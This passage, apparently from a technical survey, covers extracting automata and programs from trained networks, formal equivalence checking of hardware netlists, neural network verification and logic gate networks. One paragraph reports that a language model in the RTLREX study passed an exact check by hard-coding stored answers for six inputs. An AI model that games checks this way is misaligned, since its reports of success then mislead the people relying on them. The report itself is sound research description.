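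Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden numbers, so splitting each number's range into two intervals gives 256 boxes. With 50 hidden numbers, the same split gives 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a million billion. Other researchers instead collected hidden states from many inputs and grouped nearby ones with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters.

Both methods divide up the hidden states before extraction begins. If one cluster contains states that later lead to different outputs, the automaton will be wrong, and neither method can correct it. Researchers typically tried several settings and picked the best result by a rule of thumb.

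### Learning the automaton with queries

Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the target accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the proposed automaton and the target disagree.

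A network trained on the lock's rule can illustrate the method. It should accept any sequence of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain 000. The network accepts the empty sequence, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The sequence 000 is a counterexample. In one version of L*, the algorithm then tests how different beginnings behave when followed by the shorter endings of that counterexample:

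| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs at least four states. The beginnings 1, 01 and 001 all give the same row as the empty sequence, which shows that a 1 leads back to the start. L* thus recovers the lock's state diagram without reading any flip-flops or hidden numbers.

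The researcher can answer a membership query by running the network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate them by comparing the proposed automaton with a second, rough one, which they build by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. At first, a single region contains all the hidden states.

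They explore the two automata side by side until they find a conflict. For example, the sequences 0 and 1 may lead to different states of the proposed automaton but to the same region of hidden states. With 00 added to each, the proposed automaton rejects 000 and accepts 100, so they run the network on both. If the network classifies either sequence differently, that sequence is a counterexample for L*. If the network also rejects 000 and accepts 100, the region is too coarse, and they split it.

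Each split normally adds one region, although the first split is finer to stop the search from ending too early. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final automaton is necessary to explain how the network treated some input. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network, because both could be wrong about an untested sequence.

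### Mistakes in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues began with the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. One of them is the lock's language, and another contains the sequences with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. They recovered the correct automaton from each of seven trained networks in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered the exact intended language from 36 of them.

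The method was most informative when a network scored well on its test set but hadn't learned the intended rule. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was 100% accurate on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

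Two other networks had learned to check whether parentheses were balanced, with up to 11 levels of nesting. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, but L* produced a series of automata, each handling one more level than the last. It reached eight levels for both networks, while the version that used random sampling reached two levels for one network and three for the other. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had classified all of its more than 44,000 training examples correctly.

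Such errors were common, and they limit the method. L* can't handle noise, so it adds states to fit every irregularity. For the email network, the extraction produced useful counterexamples before it ran out of time, but the automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data.

### Turning recurrent networks into Python

L* recovers a network's behaviour without showing how the hidden values represent each state. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to recover that representation too. Their program, MIPS, trains the smallest recurrent network it can find for a task, simplifies the weights, and looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states. It then searches for short formulas that describe each update and writes them as Python code.

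For binary addition, the hidden states of one network formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, and there are 24 ways to assign 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them. MIPS tries all 24 and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. At each step, the program reads one bit from each number and updates two variables:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

Here c and d are the new bits, b is the old carry, and `^` means XOR. These are the sum and carry formulas of a full adder. In hardware, the two variables would be flip-flops, and one full adder would process the columns one at a time.

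Whole numbers appear as evenly spaced points, some of which may be missing. If a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can read the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5 times 1.5, plus 0.2. With several hidden numbers, the points form a slanted grid.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, even though the researchers had kept only tasks on which a network reached 100% accuracy. Some failures were on very small state machines. MIPS succeeded on a running total modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, each of which needs at most eight states.

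Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states were nearly discrete, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the table of updates, so no simple formula fitted it, though a person could often still see the pattern. In other cases, the network wasn't acting as a finite-state machine. For example, some networks used continuous quantities to find the most frequent number in a list, and MIPS can't turn those quantities into bits or whole numbers.

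### How many states does a network have?

Two flip-flops have at most four states, and each state is exact. Once the analyst has chosen the flip-flops and the reset state, any correct method of building the transition graph should give the same result, as REFSM and the SAT solver did. A recurrent network's hidden state has no such limit, so the number of states in the extracted machine depends partly on the method. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random 10-state automata, and L* usually recovered 10 or 11 states. When they instead divided the hidden state space of the same kinds of networks into boxes, the extraction often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

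This difference is smaller if the goal is to describe behaviour. A chip can also have several states that behave identically, and an analyst can merge them to get the smallest equivalent machine, the kind L* proposes. But the chip's original states remain exact patterns of bits that an analyst can set or read, whereas a region of hidden states is only as reliable as the inputs used to define it.

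Transformers differ further from the lock because each token can draw on stored activations from all earlier tokens, instead of a single hidden state passed from one token to the next. This store grows with the text. State-space models, another type of language model, carry forward a fixed-size list of numbers, so methods for recurrent networks should transfer to them more easily.

A transformer could follow the lock's rule without stepping through its states in order. One wrong password moves the lock from 00 to 01, from 01 to 10, or from 10 to 11. Two in a row move it from 00 to 10, or from either 01 or 10 to 11. One layer could combine each pair of neighbouring attempts into a rule like the second, and later layers could combine those rules in turn, so eight attempts would take three rounds instead of eight steps. The activations in between would represent these rules for moving between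 states, so a researcher who looked there for four clusters, one for each state, wouldn't find them.

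## Proving that a recovered description is exact

Weiss and colleagues could only approximate an equivalence query, because nobody can run a recurrent network on infinitely many sequences. A block of gates without flip-flops has finitely many possible inputs, so it is possible in principle to check whether a proposed description matches the block on all of them. A solver can often do this without trying each input.

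### Joining two designs at their outputs

To compare two designs, an engineer connects the same inputs to both and puts an XOR gate on each pair of corresponding outputs. An OR gate combines the results into one wire, which is 1 exactly when the designs disagree. A SAT solver then searches for an input that sets this wire to 1. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the designs are equivalent.

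Suppose an analyst guesses that the carry of the nine-gate full adder is ab + c. The solver might return the counterexample a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, where the gates output 0 and the guess gives 1. The analyst then tries ab + c(a XOR b). Both this formula and the real carry equal a when a and b are equal, and c when they differ. These two cases cover all eight inputs, so no counterexample exists. Solvers also split problems into cases, and in a large design a single case can rule out an enormous number of inputs.

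The search for a counterexample can also run out of time. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore allow three results in *RTLREX*: equivalent, not equivalent and unknown. They criticise WolFEx, an earlier recovery tool, because its published implementation reports success when the checker finds no counterexample within the time limit. Two designs with a pair of 32-bit inputs might disagree on just one of the 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A short search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence and doesn't prove WolFEx's answers, although they may all be right.

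### Why multipliers are hard

Equivalence checkers do much less work when the two designs have similar internal structure. If a wire in one design always carries the same value as a wire in the other, the checker can prove this once and then treat the two as a single wire.

Two multiplier designs often have few internal wires whose values always match. A 32-bit multiplier forms 1,024 one-bit products and adds them, and two designs may add them in different orders. Their final outputs agree, but most of their intermediate totals don't, so the solver has to deal with much of the design at once.

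An algebraic method avoids this by treating 0 and 1 as ordinary integers and each gate as a polynomial:

NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = ab

a OR b = a + b − ab

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

Here ab is ordinary multiplication, and + is ordinary addition. Tang and colleagues give the example of a half adder, which adds two bits without an incoming carry. Its sum is a XOR b and its carry is a AND b. The carry is worth 2, so the value of the output is

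sum + 2 × carry = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

The terms in ab cancel, which proves that the two gates add.

A full adder works in almost the same way. The five-gate version in the section on graph neural networks consists of two half adders and an OR gate. Gates x and p add a and b, so x + 2p = a + b. Gates s and q then add x and the incoming carry c, so s + 2q = x + c. Gates p and q are never both 1, because p is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and x is then 0. The outgoing carry d is therefore just p + q, and

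s + 2d = s + 2q + 2p = x + c + 2p = a + b + c

To check a 4-bit adder, one multiplies the equations for its four columns by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and adds them up. Every internal carry appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

y + 16 × (carry out of the top column) = a + b

Synthesis deleted the top carry from the example in the first section. This isn't a problem, because a 4-bit output only has to be correct modulo 16, and the extra term is 0 modulo 16. The proof needs one equation per column, although the adder has 256 possible inputs. Multipliers are also largely made of half and full adders, so similar cancellations can reduce a whole multiplier to a × b.

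The method can still fail if the polynomials grow faster than the terms cancel. Tang and colleagues normally stop at 100,000 terms, but they had to allow a million for one netlist.

### A language model proposes and other tools check

Tang and colleagues built RTLREX around these checks. It recovers source code from a netlist without flip-flops or from a complete truth table. A language model chooses which analyses to run and proposes word-level descriptions, and separate programs prove or refute each description. The model then tries to shorten any description that passes, and each new version must pass the same checks.

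One of the analyses fits an arithmetic formula by choosing inputs carefully. For example, a block with input words a and b might give these outputs:

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The first row gives the constant 3, and the next two suggest the term 2a. Changing b alone has no effect, but changing both inputs adds 1 more than the separate changes would, which suggests a term ab. The candidate is 3 + 2a + ab. Five tests can't prove it correct, so it goes to the equivalence checker.

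#### A signed number in test27

The automatic analyses found no word-level candidate for test27, a netlist with 3,160 gates. The language model used simulations to build a description out of conditions and additions, but the description failed the check. The model then requested tests in which the sum of two inputs was close to a power of 2. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, while a sum of 512 contributed −512.

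This is how a signed 10-bit number behaves. It ranges from −512 to 511, and the bits that represent 512 in an unsigned number represent −512 in a signed one. The model had treated the sum as unsigned. It corrected the affected branches to extend the signed 10-bit result to 13 bits, and the new description passed the exact check.

Random tests might have missed the mistake if they rarely produced sums of 512 or more. The model was useful here, much as an expert would be, because it could form a hypothesis and choose a revealing test, but the proof didn't depend on trusting it.

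#### Two proofs for test22

The largest netlist, test22, has 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, so the number of possible inputs has 250 digits. The recovered description is a sum of 13 products. Tang and colleagues linked it to the netlist through an intermediate design that keeps most of the original gates but rewrites the final summation as a network of explicit adders.

The original netlist and the intermediate design share most of their structure, so an ordinary equivalence checker could prove that they match. The intermediate design's explicit adders allowed the algebraic method to prove that it matches the description, a sum of products. Together, the two proofs show that the netlist matches the description.

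RTLREX can also divide a proof at an internal word. Suppose part of a netlist multiplies a and b, and the remaining gates use the product. The tool first proves that the wires connecting the two parts always carry a × b. It then replaces those wires with a new input t and proves that the remaining gates match the rest of the description for every value of t. The second condition is stricter than necessary, since some values of t may never occur, but the tool can check it without analyzing the multiplier again.

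### Thirty proofs and a hundred truth tables

Tang and colleagues tested RTLREX on 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest, recovered a word-level description of each and proved it exact. The netlists average 6,913 gates, and the descriptions average 16.6 on the contest's measure of length, which mostly counts operators.

WolFEx had reported 26 successes on these netlists, and Hybrid-DATE had reported 23. Hybrid-DATE guesses the form of an expression from the netlist's structure and solves for the unknown coefficients using random simulations. WolFEx combines several methods, including polynomial rewriting and a search for formulas that fit sampled inputs and outputs.

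The standard checks proved only 18 of RTLREX's 30 descriptions. The other 12 needed additional procedures with limits set for each proof. The netlists were easier to start from than a flattened chip because they contain no flip-flops, mostly perform arithmetic, and keep their input and output words.

RTLREX also received 100 complete truth tables with 8 to 16 input bits each. It matched every output for all 4,548,864 input combinations. It found word-level structure in 80 of the tables, including floating-point functions, multiplication and square roots.

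For the remaining 20 functions, RTLREX produced correct code made of operations on single bits. These functions may have word-level descriptions that the tool missed, or they may have none, and passing the equivalence check doesn't show which. It also doesn't show what a function is for, since a copy of the original netlist or a table listing the output for every input would pass too.

Tang and colleagues saw a subtler example when they gave the same language model the checking tools but not the specialised recovery tools. It matched 81 truth tables, and they counted 74 of those as word-level. In one case, the code computed the main function with ordinary arithmetic but substituted stored answers for six inputs, so the result was exact even though the arithmetic didn't completely explain it.

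### What an exact check would mean for a network

A description recovered from a netlist should do whatever the netlist does. Explanations of neural networks, such as the one Nanda and colleagues gave for modular addition, are usually approximate and would fail a test of exact equality, so a researcher has to decide how much error to allow and over which inputs.

The toy network in the first section shows why the inputs matter. Its neurons are max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), and its sum output is the first minus twice the second. This output is correct when a and b are bits. The network also accepts a = b = 0.5 and outputs 1, but bit addition isn't defined for those inputs, so it can't be used to judge whether that output is right.

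Researchers in neural network verification usually prove a narrower property, that no input in a specified range produces a forbidden output. They search for an input that violates the property, and as in equivalence checking, an exhaustive search that finds none is a proof. For an image classifier, the property is typically that no small change to the pixels changes the label.

For the toy network, one might want to prove that the sum output never exceeds 1 when a and b can be any numbers from 0 to 1. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Considering them separately gives an upper limit of 2, which isn't good enough. The verifier can instead split the problem at the second neuron:

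| Case | Second neuron | Sum output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≤ 1 | 0 | a + b | 1 |
| a + b ≥ 1 | a + b − 1 | 2 − (a + b) | 1 |

The limit is 1 in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes several verifiers as variations on branch and bound. They compute rough limits on the network's output and split the problem only where those limits are too loose. Verification is difficult because a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

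#### Verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (2017) reports that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with 0. One can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. Let each input x be a number between 0 and 1. For the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", one neuron computes

max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

A neural network can encode a logical formula. For each condition in the formula, a neuron can compute a value that, if the inputs are bits, is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it doesn't. Other neurons can compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that makes all these values 0 means solving the formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore be a fast solver for logical formulas, which nobody knows how to build.

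Deciding whether two blocks of gates ever disagree is also NP-complete, so NP-completeness alone doesn't make networks harder to check than chips. Hardware engineers have a practical advantage because their designs contain familiar parts and the two versions they compare often have matching internal wires. A trained network has no earlier version with matching neurons, and it may not contain the adders that the algebraic method relies on.

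### How far verification reaches

Progress is easiest to see in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

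The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, or about 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers wrote it with an AI coding tool over two months.

These figures cover problems that teams propose and vote for, and the organisers limit the total time per benchmark, so they don't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The two transformers in another benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify about 60% of their images correctly. A benchmark based on sentences verifies only a small classifier that receives the output of language models, so the proof won't show whether the language model represents a sentence badly.

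Older verification problems have become more manageable. One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds per problem.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 answers from one early-stage tool that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and Vibecheck had none. The competition's organisers usually don't know the correct answers, so they normally catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They also include networks with counterexamples hidden in advance and networks built from logical formulas with known answers, which test the tools more directly. In the longer term, they hope to require proofs that a separate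 program can check.

Rounding causes another problem that netlists don't have. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers round each step, and different software may round in a different order. An input that barely violates a property in one program may satisfy it in another. The 2026 rules let a tool keep its points if its counterexample misses by at most 0.0001 at the output, but that counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

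### Comparing a neural circuit with the whole network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these verifiers to test explanations. They place a copy of a proposed neural circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set amount. This is nearly the same as joining two netlists, except that it allows a small difference in outputs and covers only inputs near a chosen set of images.

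To find the neural circuit, they start with the whole network and remove parts one at a time, putting a part back if the check fails. They compared this with the usual approach of checking only sampled inputs. The table shows how many neural circuits from the usual approach stayed within the allowed difference throughout the region, along with the average sizes and times:

| Network's task | Sampled: passed | Sampled: parts | Proved: parts | Sampled: time | Proved: time |
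|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the neural circuits found with proofs passed. They were only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling, so a few missing parts were often enough to make the sampled circuits unreliable.

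The result also depends on which values replace the activations of the removed parts. In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues let those activations take any values that inputs in the region could produce. Depending on the task, only 33% to 63% of the neural circuits found with zero or average replacements passed this test.

They also warn that removing parts one at a time may not give the smallest neural circuit. Suppose three parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is the XOR of all three. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing parts one at a time avoids this problem under certain conditions, roughly that adding parts to a working neural circuit never breaks it.

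Their proofs establish that a neural circuit is sufficient in a particular region, but not what it computes. Its parts could still have several valid interpretations, as in Méloux and colleagues' networks. The method also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle the largest models.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A good explanation of a model should make it easier to prove how well the model performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

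The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention.

One can prove a model's exact accuracy without knowing any of this by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million. Like the truth tables, this gives no explanation, and it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

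A shorter proof uses the model's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model handles all the relevant sequences of this kind correctly, it must also handle sequences that mix more numbers. For 10, 30, 50, 20, the proof checks sequences that contain 50 and 20 along with either 10 or 30, but not both. Even shorter proofs use the explanation of the attention pattern to consider only pairs of numbers.

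Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, keeping averages together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, treating terms separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking triples takes about 4 million times less work than running every input and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Checking pairs reduces the work by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee much further. The models' actual accuracy doesn't change, so the drop in the guarantee measures what the proof fails to capture.

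The last two rows show that a little more understanding can strengthen the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a score is y + g, where y can be anything from 0 to 10 and g is always −y. The score is always 0. A proof that bounds the terms separately would use the worst value of each, 0 for y and −10 for g, and so would only guarantee a score of at least −10. Bounding y together with the average behaviour of g avoids this. In the real models, the same method doubled the guarantee.

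Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as ablations that give each unexplained part whatever value would reduce the model's performance most. Explanations that fitted the attention pattern more closely tended to give better guarantees, even among proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to judge mechanistic explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. It also cites later applications by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

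Scaling the method up will be difficult because small unexplained errors accumulate. The attention pattern depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of that product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee.

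A gate's output in a chip is either right or wrong, and an adder that has been proved correct contributes no error to the next part of the proof. A neural network's small errors may mostly cancel in practice, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst-case error, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

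## Networks trained as logic gates

Exact proofs are easier for chips partly because every wire carries 0 or 1. Ordinary trained networks have finely graded values, and they also have no designer, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them difficult to read. Some researchers train networks made of logic gates. The result is a real netlist that nobody designed, which completes a set of four cases:

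| | People designed it | Training produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Values are 0 or 1 | Chip netlist | Logic gate network |
| Values are finely graded | Transformer compiled by Tracr | Ordinary neural network |

If logic gate networks are as readable as chips, graded values are probably the main obstacle to understanding ordinary networks. But if logic gate networks are still hard to read, the absence of design is enough to cause the difficulty, even without graded values.

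### Training a single gate

A two-input gate can compute 16 different functions, since each of the four input pairs can give 0 or 1. Training works by small adjustments, but there is no gate halfway between AND and OR. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, solve this by making each node a weighted mixture of all 16 functions. They write each function in arithmetic form, as the algebraic proofs for multipliers do, so that it also accepts values between 0 and 1. For the inputs 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and OR gives 0.98.

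Each node has 16 adjustable numbers, w₀ to w₁₅. Function i has the share

pᵢ = e^wᵢ / (e^w₀ + e^w₁ + … + e^w₁₅)

and the node outputs the average of the 16 results, weighted by these shares.

Suppose a node has to learn AND from the four input pairs, and all its numbers start at 0. Every function then has a share of 1/16. Half of the functions give 1 on any particular pair, so the node always outputs 0.5. Training changes each number in the direction that reduces the squared error. At this starting point, the change is proportional to the number of pairs the function gets right minus the number it gets wrong. With a convenient step size, one step gives:

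| Function | Number w | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 15.0% |
| Four functions wrong on one pair | 0.5 | 9.1% |
| Six functions wrong on two pairs | 0 | 5.5% |
| Four functions wrong on three pairs | −0.5 | 3.3% |
| NAND, wrong on all four | −1 | 2.0% |

The node now outputs 0.62 when both inputs are 1 and 0.38 otherwise. Each of the 15 functions other than AND is wrong on at least one input pair, so once the error on every pair has fallen to 0.01, their combined share is at most 4%. After training, the researcher keeps only the function with the largest share, and the node becomes an ordinary AND gate.

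Petersen and colleagues divide the last layer of a full network into one group of gates per class, count the 1s in each group, and choose the class with the highest count. Training adjusts all the nodes together to improve these counts, without giving any node its own target. Each node reads two wires chosen at random, and training never changes this wiring.

Keeping one function per node can change the network's behaviour. A node that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 0, but the final AND gate outputs 0. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, such differences reduce accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They matter more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost half of a network trained on CIFAR-10 can remain unused, which creates a gap between the trained mixture and the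 final gates. Adding random noise during training reduced this gap by 98%. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead proposes choosing each final gate by its effect on the task.

### Accuracy and size

Researchers mostly build these networks for speed. One with 16 million gates classifies more than 41 million photographs per second on an FPGA.

The 2022 networks classified digits with 97.7% accuracy using 48,000 gates and 98.5% using 384,000. On CIFAR-10, the largest network had 5.12 million gates and reached only 62.1%. Random wiring contributed to the low accuracy because it ignores which pixels are next to each other. *LILogic Net* (2025) trains the wiring too, and reaches nearly the same accuracy with a twentieth of the gates.

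*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne et al., 2024) arranges gates in small trees and applies each tree at every position in the image. Each gate starts as a pass-through that copies one of its inputs. Without this initialization, one network's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.2%. The largest network reached 86.3%, and *ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas et al., 2026) still calls it the strongest logic network trained from scratch.

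Fojcik and colleagues get a much better result by starting from a trained ResNet, an ordinary image network. They replace it one layer at a time with four-input lookup tables and train each new layer to reproduce the old layer's output. The ResNet's weights also determine which bits each table reads. Choosing those bits at random lowered one network's score by 15.6 percentage points.

| Network | Wiring | Size | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
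|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | Random | 5.12 million gates | 62.1% |
| *LILogic Net* | Learned | 256,000 gates | 61.0% |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | Random within small image regions | 61 million gates | 86.3% |
| Fojcik and colleagues | Taken from a ResNet | 12.8 million lookup tables | 95.7% |

The network in the last row is only partly a netlist without a designer. Its lookup tables are learned, but its researchers designed the counters that add up the tables' outputs and the multi-bit integers that pass between layers. Those integers seem to matter for accuracy. When Fojcik and colleagues rounded them to one bit in a smaller network, accuracy fell by 4.9 points even after further training, whereas rounding to three bits did not reduce it. Better accuracy therefore came partly from bringing back graded values, though a netlist analyst would recognise them as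 words.

### Binarized networks

A binarized network keeps the weights and neurons of an ordinary one but restricts weights and activations to +1 and −1. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1, multiplying an input by a weight means testing whether two bits match. An XNOR gate, the opposite of XOR, does this. If m of a neuron's n inputs match their weights, the weighted sum is

m − (n − m) = 2m − n

so the neuron only has to count matches and compare the count with a threshold.

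For example, a neuron with the weights +1, −1 and +1 might receive the inputs +1, +1 and −1. The products are +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1, the weights are 101 and the inputs are 110, so only the first bit matches. With a threshold of two matches, the neuron outputs 0.

If all three weights are +1, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1. This is the carry function of a full adder. A bitslice search would correctly match the function and label the neuron a carry, even in a network that recognises traffic signs and never adds two numbers. The analyst would have to look at the surrounding gates to notice that no gate computes the matching sum.

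Binarized networks become very large netlists. Petersen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that multiplying one input by a weight and adding the result to the sum takes about eight gates. Many image networks apply the same weight at many positions, and each use requires more gates. BinaryNet, which reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, needs 4.09 billion gates, compared with 61 million for Petersen and colleagues' own network, which reached 86.3%. Once training has fixed the weights, the XNOR gate for each multiplication reduces to a wire or an inverter, so nearly all of the gates belong to the counters that compute the sums. Counters are standard circuits, so a netlist tool could identify a great deal of arithmetic in such a network without revealing anything about what the network had learned.

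#### Turning neurons into logical conditions

A SAT solver takes the network as a Boolean formula. Six conditions are enough to describe a neuron whose output y is 1 when at least two of its inputs a, b and c are 1, and 0 otherwise. For each pair of inputs, one condition requires y to be 1 if both inputs are 1, and another requires y to be 0 if both are 0.

This doesn't work for a neuron with 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 500, because there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to choose 500 inputs. A practical encoding adds variables for partial counts. Let s(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i inputs match their weights, and let mᵢ mean that input i matches. Then

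s(i, j) = s(i − 1, j) OR (mᵢ AND s(i − 1, j − 1))

and the neuron's output is s(1000, 500). This takes at most about 500,000 variables instead of an impossible number of conditions.

Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they can share partial counts wherever their weights agree. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) uses this sharing to reduce the solver's work. In two tests, the solver searched for an input that gave two classes high scores at once. On a digit network with three layers of 100 neurons, it timed out after 90 minutes without sharing and found such an input in 11 minutes with sharing. On a traffic-sign network with 2,352 inputs and three layers of 1,000 neurons, it ran out of memory without sharing and found one in under 10 minutes with sharing. Proving that no such input exists can be much harder.

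The main advantage of a Boolean formula is that standard tools can handle it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that SAT solvers already produce proofs that a separate program can check, while few tools for ordinary networks do. Model counters can also determine how many inputs violate a property, not just whether any do. But methods that compute bounds on a network's output still scale to much larger networks.

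#### Verifying a learned netlist

Logic gate networks are simpler to encode for a solver, because each gate becomes a few short conditions and only the final vote needs counting. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the structure of these networks "netlist-like" and test the networks for fairness. They encode two copies of the same network, much as an equivalence checker joins two designs. Each copy receives a description of one person, and the two people differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The solver then searches for a case where the network is confident about the first person but gives the second a different label.

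The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and used data on subjects such as credit and income. The solver finished within eight hours for all of them except those with more than 100 gates per layer on a German credit dataset. The largest had 900 gates, compared with 48,000 in the smaller digit network from 2022. Proofs about these networks can be stated exactly because every value is 0 or 1, but they can still be hard to find.

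### What researchers have found inside

Petersen and colleagues counted the gates of each type in a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 gates each. AND, OR and their inverses were relatively common in the first layer. The middle layers had more gates that only copied or inverted an input, and XOR and XNOR were the most common gates in the last layer. The counts show that the mix of gates differs between layers after training, but not what any gate detects.

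Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, measured the distance between whole trees of gates by counting the input pairs on which corresponding gates differ. XOR and OR differ on one pair, for example, and XOR and AND on three. As they widened the first layer from 128 to 512 trees, the average distance between trees fell from 3.05 to 1.86 and accuracy levelled off. Much of the extra width went to near-duplicates, especially among the gates that read a tree's inputs.

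A bitslice search might be able to use this kind of repetition, but the measure ignores which wires a tree reads, so two trees with identical gates might detect different patterns. Trees could also look alike just because many of their gates are pass-throughs.

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) describes networks that learn their wiring as well as their gates. A trained network is a set of logic rules that vote for each class. These rules are exact, but a person can only follow them if they are few and short. A single wire can also represent several unrelated features, so superposition doesn't depend on graded values. For example, if a gate computes the OR of a wheel detector and a beak detector, its output is always 0 or 1, but later gates need other wires to distinguish the two features.

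#### Learned rules for cellular automata

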